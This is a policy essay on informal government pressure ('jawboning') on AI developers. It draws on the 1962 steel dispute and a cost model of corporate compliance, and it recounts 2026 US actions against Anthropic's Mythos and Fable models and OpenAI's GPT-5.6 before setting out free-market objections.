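# Government jawboning of AI companies over safety: is official pressure legitimate?

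## What jawboning is and why companies give in to it

Jawboning is informal pressure by government officials on a private company to do something that no law or formal order requires. An official might make a speech, phone the chief executive, or hint that a contract is under review. Americans have used the word since the 1960s, at first for pressure over steel prices and more recently for pressure on social media companies over the posts they carry. Since 2023, US officials have used the same methods on AI developers, pressing them to test, delay, restrict or withdraw models that the officials consider dangerous. Defenders of the practice argue that a handful of firms are making decisions that affect everyone's safety, and that elected officials should be able to object. Critics reply that if the government wants something from a company, it should pass a law.

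The companies at issue build frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. In the United States, these companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and perhaps one or two others. Congress has passed no law setting safety rules for these models. The federal government tests them through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, but only by agreement with the developers. CAISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), CAISI can evaluate a model before and after release, and developers may hand over versions with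 the safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements give CAISI no legal power to stop a release. Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

That leaves worried officials with private calls and public statements. Two former members of Facebook's policy staff, writing for the Knight Institute (2023), described a similar pattern in their own industry, where anger at social media grew, legislation stalled, and officials turned to jawboning instead. They expected the cycle to start again with AI. The White House did finalize a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but it had not published the framework by the following month, according to CBS News'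 *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### From exhortation to order

Legal scholars define jawboning differently. Lakier (2026), in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, defines it as informal efforts to get companies to do what officials either cannot or do not want to compel. Bambauer, in *Against Jawboning*, limits it to threats that lie at the edge of an official's authority or outside it. He classifies government pressure by how much compulsion it involves, from persuasion to hard sanctions, and by how much legal authorization it has, from formally specified to none. Jawboning, in his sense, combines a lot of compulsion with little authority. CELE's *Jawboning and lawboning* presents his two scales as a compass. Lakier's wider definition suits AI safety better, because some of the officials who press AI developers have a relevant power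 but would rather not use it.

The mildest form of jawboning is general exhortation, in which an official says that AI companies ought to be careful but names none of them. Criticism of a named firm is stronger, and it includes official public warnings that a product or a company's conduct is dangerous or unacceptable. Officials can also make requests in private. In June 2026 White House officials asked OpenAI to limit its GPT 5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners, according to CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026); no statute required OpenAI to agree.

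Officials also make threats, though they seldom spell them out. When Facebook refused to take down altered videos of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, she said the company cared only about getting its tax cuts and avoiding antitrust action. The former staff writing for the Knight Institute count this as a vague threat, which seems right, because she demanded nothing but her point would have been clear to anyone at Facebook.

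A binding order is at the far end of the range and is no longer jawboning. It rests on a stated legal power, and the company can challenge it in court. An order can follow jawboning within hours. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, reported for Politico that senior officials spent a day trying to talk Anthropic into voluntarily pulling its new Fable model before the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company in June 2026. An export control directive is a binding order that restricts foreign countries' or foreign nationals' access to a technology. The officials' earlier phone calls were jawboning, though the possibility of a directive presumably added to the pressure.

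Will Duffield writes in a paper for the Cato Institute (2022) that the line between demands and requests is "blurry, and often subjectively drawn". In *The Jawboning Cases End with a Bang Disguised by a Whimper*, Bambauer (2024) proposes that judges look separately at the threat, the official's authority to justify it and the official's power to carry it out. Whether or not courts accept this as a test for coercion, it is a useful way to describe pressure, because an official can have considerable power over a company but no authority to make a particular demand.

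### The steel dispute of 1962

The term "jawboning" entered the political vocabulary through an episode that began in early 1962, when President Kennedy's administration published guideposts for wages and prices. If output per hour and hourly pay both rise by 3% a year across the economy, the labor cost of each unit of output stays flat, and so can the general price level. Under the guideposts, wages in every industry should therefore rise at the economy-wide rate of productivity growth. An industry whose productivity grew faster than that should cut its prices, and one that lagged could raise them. There were exceptions, for instance where an industry could not attract enough workers or capital. The guideposts were explicitly voluntary. The administration rejected mandatory controls in peacetime and hoped that an informed public would keep large firms and unions responsible. Economists later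 tried to measure the results.

Steel was the obvious test. The administration pressed the steelworkers' union to limit its wage demands, and in early April the union signed a contract that Kennedy praised as non-inflationary. On the evening of April 10, US Steel announced price increases averaging $6 a ton, effective at midnight, according to Realtime1960s, a site that retells the decade's news day by day. Other large producers announced nearly identical increases the next day.

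Kennedy (1962), in *The President's News Conference*, called the steel price increases "a wholly unjustifiable and irresponsible defiance of the public interest". He contrasted the executives' pursuit of profit with the service of reservists who had been called up and the deaths of four servicemen in Vietnam that week. He also said that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission were examining the companies' conduct, the Defense Department was reviewing its implications for procurement, and members of Congress were planning inquiries. In the same statement he conceded that price decisions "are and ought to be freely and privately made", with limited exceptions. Lakier describes him as holding the companies to an earlier agreement not to raise prices, but Kennedy told reporters that he had never asked for one, because doing so would be "passing over the line of propriety". By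 his own account, then, he was punishing the breach of an understanding that he had thought it improper to request. US Steel replied that it owed the public and its stockholders whatever pricing kept it competitive, however unpopular.

Before dawn on April 12, FBI agents acting on Kennedy's orders woke reporters in Philadelphia to ask about a Bethlehem Steel stockholders' meeting, Time reported. Two reporters there had recorded Bethlehem's president opposing any price rise, though he now denied saying so. That night the attorney general, the president's brother Robert, ordered a grand jury investigation under the Sherman Antitrust Act, according to Realtime1960s' *Robert F. Kennedy Orders Grand Jury Investigation into Steel Companies*. Officials also threatened to move government orders to companies that had held their prices, while Kennedy and his advisers pressed the industry in private,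 according to Rubenstein's *President Brought Multi-Faceted Pressure to Bear on Steel Industry Titans*.

On April 13 Inland Steel and Kaiser Steel said they would not raise prices. Bethlehem canceled its increase, and US Steel did the same that afternoon, 72 hours after announcing its own. By early evening seven of the eight companies that had raised prices had reversed their increases, according to Realtime1960s, and Wheeling Steel followed the next day.

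The president's part in this is harder to judge than the timetable suggests. Demand was already soft because steel users had stocked up in case the labor talks failed, and for months the mills had struggled to hold even their old prices on some products, as Time noted. A uniform price rise also works only if nearly every producer joins it. Once Inland and Kaiser stayed out, US Steel risked losing customers at the higher price whether or not the Justice Department filed a case. Kennedy had said he was counting on this. In such a weak market, the administration needed only a couple of holdouts and did not have to frighten the whole industry.

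The formal side of the campaign went much more slowly. The Senate Subcommittee on Antitrust and Monopoly subpoenaed steel companies on April 12. *Steel Inquiry After Price Retreat*, a newspaper report, describes demands for the production costs of 12 firms, including firms that had not raised prices. Some companies refused to hand over documents, including some that had dropped a price increase within three days of a speech. They were still resisting four months later, in late August, when the subcommittee issued new subpoenas to four companies and nine of their officers.

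Soon after the dispute, a grand jury indicted US Steel and three other companies on antitrust charges, and Wall Street saw it as revenge, according to Time. But according to a Justice Department bulletin, at least one of that spring's steel indictments, a price-fixing case over forgings, came out of hearings that began in December 1961, well before the price rise. Investors and executives could not easily have told whether an indictment was retaliation, and that uncertainty is useful to an official who wants the next company to be careful. The economist Milton Friedman soon criticized the episode.

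### What officials can hold over an AI developer

Kennedy had antitrust law, defense orders and public opinion. An official dealing with an AI developer today has those and several more.

The government can put pressure on AI companies as a customer. In 2025 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI each won a defense contract worth up to $200 million, according to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*. These sums are modest for companies of this size, but losing a contract may also worry a company's other customers. Export controls give the government more leverage. The June 2026 directive forced Anthropic to take a newly released product off the market.

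Investigations are expensive and distracting for a company even when they end in no action against it, and they can turn up embarrassing emails. Many officials can start one. Representative Jim Jordan subpoenaed 16 technology companies in March 2025 over alleged pressure from the previous administration, and that summer Missouri's attorney general threatened four chatbot makers with a consumer-protection claim. AI developers also need permission for things that software companies once did without it. Antitrust agencies can review their purchases of startups, and their data centers need permits, power and grid connections. An agency can delay any of these without giving a reason traceable to a dispute over safety.

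Finally, companies give in to protect their reputations. After the export controls were imposed, a senior administration official publicly blamed them on Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A company that sells its products partly on being careful has a lot to lose from such an accusation.

Officials can back a request with a threat that has nothing to do with it. The former Facebook staff describe meetings in which an official pushed for one outcome and, when the staff declined, threatened to punish the company in some other way. So a company weighing a safety request has to consider everything it will want from the government over the next few years, as well as what safety law allows.

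### The arithmetic of giving in

A simple model captures most of this. Let C be the cost of complying, p the chance that officials carry out the threat, L the loss if they do, and R the reputational cost of refusing. The company complies when

C < (p × L) + R

Suppose officials ask a developer to hold back a model, and the delay would cost it $50 million. It puts the chance of serious punishment at only 5%, but the punishment would cost $2 billion. The expected loss from refusing is 5% of $2 billion, or $100 million, twice the cost of the delay. The company complies, although it thinks the threat is 95% likely to come to nothing. With these invented figures the break-even point is a chance of 2.5%. A few variations:

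| Situation | Cost of complying | Chance × loss | Reputational cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat at 5% | $50m | $100m | $0 | Complies |
| Threat at 2% | $50m | $40m | $0 | Refuses |
| Threat at 2%, refusal becomes public | $50m | $40m | $20m | Complies |
| Public warning, no threat | $50m | $0 | $60m | Complies |

This is why officials with weak legal authority can still influence a company. The chance p is the chance that officials act multiplied by the chance that their action survives in court. If the company thinks they are 50% likely to act and 10% likely to win, p is still 5%. Its lawyers can truthfully tell the board that the government would lose nine cases out of ten, and the board will still vote to comply. The company can also lose money while it waits for a court to strike down an order. If that loss is $100 million, the expected cost of refusing rises from $100 million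 to $145 million.

The Missouri case shows the mechanism clearly, although it concerned political speech, not safety. The attorney general complained that chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Two First Amendment scholars told Platformer that the companies stood on solid legal ground, but none of the companies spoke up. Evelyn Douek, one of the two scholars, said that "the formal rule doesn't matter" when companies have political reasons to placate officials rather than resist them. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst who expected much AI regulation to happen this way, made a similar point in the R Street Institute's *As AI booms, fear spreads that Biden is undercutting U.S. industry*. He compared implied regulation to the sword of Damocles, which need only hang in the room to have an effect.

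Companies do refuse, and the model helps explain when. For years officials asked technology companies to build ways for law enforcement to read encrypted data, and the companies largely said no. Complying would have weakened the product for every user, so C was very large. What rivals do also matters. A Senate office once told Facebook's staff that it could not get a ban on a certain kind of political ad targeting through the Senate, so it would press the companies one by one and hope the rest would follow the first. How much a delay would hurt an AI developer depends heavily on whether its competitors are also waiting, which gives officials a reason to press all of them at once.

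The model is crude. It treats each request as a one-off, although giving in may invite the next one. It also assumes that someone senior makes the decision calmly. The first-hand account from the Knight Institute describes a messier process, in which junior employees faced powerful congressional staff, executives made hurried decisions to stop the public ridicule, and the company badly wanted people to like it again.

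A public warning can work even when p is zero. Customers hear that a product is unsafe and hold off buying it, employees ask questions, and investors worry about liability. These reactions add to R, whose size depends on whether people believe the official. The company can answer in public and may win the argument. R is much smaller for a private request, since few outsiders will know that the company refused. If a private request works, either the official has convinced the company that the danger is real, or the company is thinking about p and L.

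In practice the channels are hard to separate. Kennedy's news conference was a public appeal, but he also used it to list pending investigations. The Columbia Journalism Review said the clash might be a milestone in how presidents use communications. US Steel's shares fell to their lowest since 1958, but Time attributed the market's drop to worries that the White House would declare war on business as a whole, so the investors who sold may have had no view on whether $6 a ton was fair.

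## How the US government pressed AI developers over model releases in 2026

Between April and July 2026, the US government used private requests, an ultimatum and a binding order to control who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Most arguments about jawboning over AI safety now start from these events. Much of the record comes from anonymous officials and people close to the companies, who contradict each other on important points. The more reliable sources are an executive order, Commerce Department letters that reporters obtained, and Anthropic's own statements.

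### The request to hold back Mythos

In early April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find unknown flaws in software and chain them into working attacks. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release and instead gave it to 12 American technology and financial firms, under a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems first. Anthropic then added about 40 US software companies in consultation with security agencies, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026).

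By late April, Anthropic wanted to give roughly 70 more organizations access to Mythos. That would have brought the total to about 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Members of the administration privately told the company that they disagreed. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and an official then confirmed it on April 29 to Lowenkron and Anderson, in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*.

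Officials gave two reasons. One was that Mythos might reach the wrong people, and a small group of unauthorized users had gained access to it on the day Anthropic announced it. The other was that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve more users without slowing the government's use of the model. The second reason has little to do with public danger, because the government was acting as a customer asking its supplier not to take on other customers. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was in "collaborative conversations" with the government about adding partners, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

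No law backed the request. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that Anthropic could in theory have ignored it, and that the government's leverage was the threat of worsening a poor relationship. Relations were poor because the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after contract talks broke down. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

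Anthropic's reply did not say whether it would hold back. But Glasswing still had only around 50 members on June 2, when the company announced an expansion to roughly 200 in collaboration with the government (Reuters, *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners*, 2026). So for about five weeks Anthropic seems to have done what officials wanted. Among those harmed were the organizations left waiting, which could not use Mythos to look for holes in their own software.

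Meanwhile, Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas, and the administration had approved it. That is more than the 70 it opposed in April, which suggests that officials cared about having a say over the partners at least as much as about their number. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that one was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company at the government's request. The episode still damaged trust, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was urging emergency export controls before Anthropic released its next model. If that is right, the administration was already discussing an order while it was still making requests of Anthropic.

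### The order Trump declined to sign in May

In May the technology industry's allies made phone calls of their own, to the president. The White House had drafted an executive order to set up a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before release, and had invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing on May 21. It called off the event about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already on their way to Washington. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the White House's former AI and crypto czar, called the president that morning and, in one official's words, "derailed it". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) also mentions reported calls from other technology leaders.

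Trump said that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Sacks had reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary review could become de facto licensing, in which companies need official approval in practice though no law requires it. The worry had some basis. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* noted that some officials had publicly compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI". The draft also provided for a 90-day window before release. Developers had released six models in one recent three-month period, according to Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, so a queue could easily have formed.

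Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the downside was worth accepting, partly because officials would otherwise still get access through back channels, on terms set case by case. They warned that when a real scare came, the country would have only "whatever a White House under immense political pressure can cook up in short order". They published this on May 26, 16 days before the scare came.

### Executive Order 14409

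Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. Most of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the government's own cyber defenses. Section 3 covers frontier models and gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency two tasks to complete within 60 days, by August 1.

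The first was to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it. The second was to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use. The government's access comes before the release to those partners, so the wait before a public launch could be longer than 30 days.

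To address fears of licensing, clause 3(c) provides that nothing in section 3 shall be read to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This stops officials from treating section 3 as the source of a licensing power, but an agency can still use any power it already has under another law, and section 5 expressly preserves those powers. Tech Policy Press therefore read the clause too broadly when it took it to forbid an FDA for AI outright. Section 5 also rules out any right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that felt forced into "voluntary" review could not sue on the basis of clause 3(c).

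On paper, cooperation under the order was voluntary, and refusal carried no penalty. But sources told Lawrence that officials had made clear to Anthropic that its next release would be the first test case for the new policy. Anthropic made that release on June 9, a week after the signing and almost two months before the framework was due.

### The ultimatum of June 12

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public, with safeguards meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests and pass them to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Whether the government had agreed to the launch is disputed. Anthropic says it received explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company claimed only that Anthropic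 had notified the government several times and nobody had objected.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, soon found a way past Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about it on June 11 and then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy raised the matter on a call about something else and was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading lab's models. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Cai and Haslett that the company was responding to an official request for feedback. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios.

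The two sides describe the next day, Friday, June 12, very differently. In the government's account, Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles discussed the model in the morning, and officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw it. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a senior White House official who told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only as "a last resort", after hours of begging the company to cooperate. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

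People close to Anthropic say the pressure started when the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which it did not describe. They say Anthropic had received no earlier sign that officials saw Fable as a threat. Its executives then argued that the bypass was simple and exposed no flaw in Fable's safety systems, and that other models could do the same things. The company denies ever refusing to fix anything. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei could be reached. An official told Lawrence that Anthropic had said he was at a wellness retreat, while a source close to the company said that there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

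It matters which version is right because hours of argument about evidence would be an attempt to persuade, even if a tense one, while a 90-minute deadline without an explanation gives a company no reasons to consider. It is also unclear whether officials named export controls as the penalty before imposing them. Anthropic let the deadline pass at 2:30 with both models still running, and gave way only when the binding order arrived almost three hours later.

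### The export control directive

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic by letter not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a license. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Trump had personally authorized the restriction.

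Anthropic took both models offline for everyone by about 10 p.m., although the letter did not tell it to cut off Americans. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, and the ban also covered foreigners living in the United States, including its own employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, Anthropic said it would comply but objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow flaw. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop all new releases by frontier developers. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

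The government could point to Anthropic's own statements that models of this class were too dangerous for the public, and to its assurances to officials that Fable's safeguards contained the danger. Within two days, one of Anthropic's largest investors, which had little to gain from embarrassing it, reported a way to bypass them. Officials believed that the bypass opened up the model's full cyber abilities, and they say the company brushed them off when they raised it. "Had Anthropic taken it seriously" and moved to fix or pause the model, a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios, "this would have never happened". The administration also suspected that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos, according to *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). That suspicion explains, as the bypass alone does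 not, why the directive covered Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use and which had fewer safeguards to get around.

The published evidence about the bypass favors Anthropic, though much of it comes from Anthropic. The company said on the day that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same ones. In one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, but all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what was in it.

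That does not fully answer the government's worry, because officials who have just learned that a safeguard failed in a small way cannot know that same evening whether it will fail in a large one. Anthropic had said at launch that someone would probably find a broader bypass eventually, and that it relied on monitoring and several layers of defense, not on any one barrier. But the same is true of every developer's safeguards. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard rival models as threats because none surpassed the level of Mythos, and that any model that reached that level would have to go through the administration. That position is coherent, but it is also a licensing rule, and the president had disclaimed any authority for one in his own order ten days earlier.

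### Whether Commerce had the power

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a license for a particular export. Lutnick cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the export regulations allow BIS to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

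Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department's legal grounds covered controls this broad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it novel to treat a model as a controlled item and access to it as an export. The firm conceded that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security had some factual basis for seeing a military-intelligence risk, given what the models could reportedly do. But using that risk to justify controlling access by every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose, had no precedent.

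The harder question is whether giving foreigners access to Fable counts as an export. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, and never sees the model's code or its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the agency power over remote access, which suggests that it doesn't already have that power.

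The department's best reply is probably that access to a model may amount to release of its technology if rivals can extract that technology through distillation. In distillation, a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to reverse engineering. Engineers can sometimes work backward from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the program as a deemed export. If the possibility of such laborious extraction does not make sharing a program an export, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a model one.

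An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on June 23 to overturn the directive, while Anthropic itself was negotiating. As with the steel companies in 1962, the strength of the government's legal case mattered less than how long the company could wait. Anthropic's best products were unavailable while competitors sold theirs, and it had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and filed confidentially to go public.

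The directive also got little review inside the government. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed it and did not need to. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and for that evaluation he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true if, for instance, the evaluation was about who might get hold of the models rather than how well the safeguards worked, but nobody outside the government can tell.

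### Access returns, with conditions

Talks began that weekend. Lutnick and Cairncross spoke to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, and the company sent senior technical staff to Washington. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods. Access began to return ten days later, on June 26.

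| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Offline for everyone | Offline for everyone | Not yet released |
| June 26 | Still offline | Back for a list of approved US organizations | Preview for selected partners |
| June 30 | Controls lifted; public again the next day | Controls lifted; talks on wider access continue | Preview continues |
| July | Public | Selected partners | Wide release |

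Lutnick's letter of June 26 waived the license requirement for organizations named in an annex and for the foreign employees of both those organizations and Anthropic. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Wingrove and Metz (2026) observed in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy him. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models.

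Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that it said stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though the filter also made Fable block more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The other terms covered much more than the flaw. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He could reimpose the restrictions if it failed to keep these commitments. Anthropic also promised government testers early access before major releases, staff to work alongside them and a significant allocation of computing power. Some of this extended work it was already doing voluntarily.

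The directive took a product off the market and gave officials something to trade for promises about models that did not yet exist. Lutnick's letter of June 12 did not require Anthropic to accept testing of its next model. The company may well have wanted to offer it, since it had long favored outside tests, but it made the offer while its main products were subject to a license requirement. The requests also continued after the order ended. On the day the controls ended, when Anthropic no longer needed a license to serve anyone, it said it was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

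### OpenAI and GPT-5.6

The White House asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to delay the broad launch of GPT-5.6. On June 26, OpenAI announced that it would start with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It described this as a "short-term step" while the administration worked out a repeatable process. The June 2 order had outlined a similar staged release, to trusted partners first, but participation was voluntary and the framework did not yet exist.

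Nobody has reported an explicit threat to OpenAI, and perhaps none was needed. Two weeks earlier, its closest competitor, Anthropic, had turned down a request and lost its best models the same evening. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person familiar with the Anthropic directive told Axios at the time. In the earlier model of compliance, this must have raised p, OpenAI's estimate of the chance that officials would act.

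The delay lasted a few weeks, and its financial cost is hard to estimate. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the new restrictions "hugely bearish" for investors, because a lab is worth less if the government might delay its best products. Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic two weeks earlier, now warned against departing from a pro-innovation strategy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote during the delay that the process wasn't quite what the company thought optimal. After the wide release in July, he told CNBC that the process had been "very productive", though he has reason to say so whatever he thinks, because he will need the same officials' goodwill for his next model.

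It is unclear whether the government approved the release. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reported that both companies' models had received nods from the government, but that the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision. Lutnick had been less careful about Fable, writing in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it. Only the White House's wording fits clause 3(c), since approving releases would be the kind of system the president had disclaimed. But it left OpenAI, which had waited for officials to be satisfied, without a decision it could rely on if they later changed their minds.

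At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next frontier lab to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the pathway in the June order. The order still described that pathway as voluntary.

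## The free-market and libertarian objection

Kessler reminded Congress that his bureau had tools to use on companies that strayed from a voluntary process. Free-market economists have objected to this kind of pressure since the 1960s. The people who make the case today mostly write for think tanks and opinion pages, and they borrow heavily from the economists Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman. They disagree about how much AI regulation there should be, if any, but they all dislike officials getting their way with a company by means other than law. They have several reasons, and a reader could accept one and reject the rest.

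### Rules known in advance

In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek (1944) argued that a free country differs from one under arbitrary rule mainly because its government follows "rules fixed and announced beforehand", so people can foresee how officials will use force and plan around it. He compared such rules to the Highway Code. The state may set traffic rules and put up signposts, but it shouldn't tell people where to drive.

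Hayek gave an economic and a moral reason for preferring general rules to case-by-case official decisions. The economic reason is that only the people on the spot know their own circumstances, and they can't use that knowledge well unless they can predict what the state will do. They can't predict an official who decides every case on its full merits, however thoughtful he is. The moral reason is that a legislator who writes a general rule can be impartial because he doesn't know whom it will help or hurt, while an official who can see exactly how his decision will affect each person has to take sides.

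The June directive fails this test badly. It named one company and cited no published standard, and the later exceptions were at Lutnick's discretion. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, complained that no one knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. The industry also could not have guessed that the government would use export controls this way. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) pointed out that the same administration had set out to strip away AI oversight in January 2025.

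Not every act of Congress would satisfy Hayek. He wrote that if a statute lets a board do whatever it pleases, the board's actions are legal but not subject to the rule of law. Friedman, in FEE's *Morality and Controls* (1972), made the same objection to President Nixon's wage and price controls, under which a few appointees set prices by specific orders rather than by a standard that applied to everyone. So a law that let the Commerce Secretary hold back any model he considered dangerous would be little better than a phone call pressuring the company, unless the law also defined what makes a model dangerous.

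The best reply is that nobody could have written that definition in time. Anthropic announced Mythos in early April, and by the end of the month the White House was trying to stop it from spreading. Hayek's rules cover types of situation, and a new capability may not fit any type that legislators have thought of. This reply is fair about capabilities but weaker about procedure, because Congress can set rules for who decides, on what evidence, within how many days, and how a company appeals before knowing what the next model will do. The June 2 executive order does a little of this with its 30-day limit on government access, though the test for which models it covers is classified.

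Elsewhere in *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek accepted safety regulations, such as bans on certain poisons or special precautions in their use, so long as they applied to all producers equally. He asked only whether the benefits of a particular restriction outweighed its disadvantages. He could have accepted a requirement that every developer test its models for hacking ability, but he would have objected to an official phoning one developer and not the others.

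### Requests that companies cannot refuse

Friedman thought that a request from someone who can punish you is an order. In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman (1962) wrote that the 1962 steel dispute showed "how much of the power needed for a police state was already available". He was referring to threats to bring antitrust suits and inspect steel executives' tax reports. Congress had created those powers to break up cartels and collect taxes, but Kennedy could influence the price of steel with them because the executives knew he could use them against them.

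A later example of Friedman's is closer to what happened to OpenAI. In 1971 Nixon asked companies not to raise their dividends, although he had no legal power to stop them. Officials monitored the companies and, when a handful disobeyed, called them to Washington and criticized them in public. Friedman wrote in FEE that he knew of only one small company that had refused on principle.

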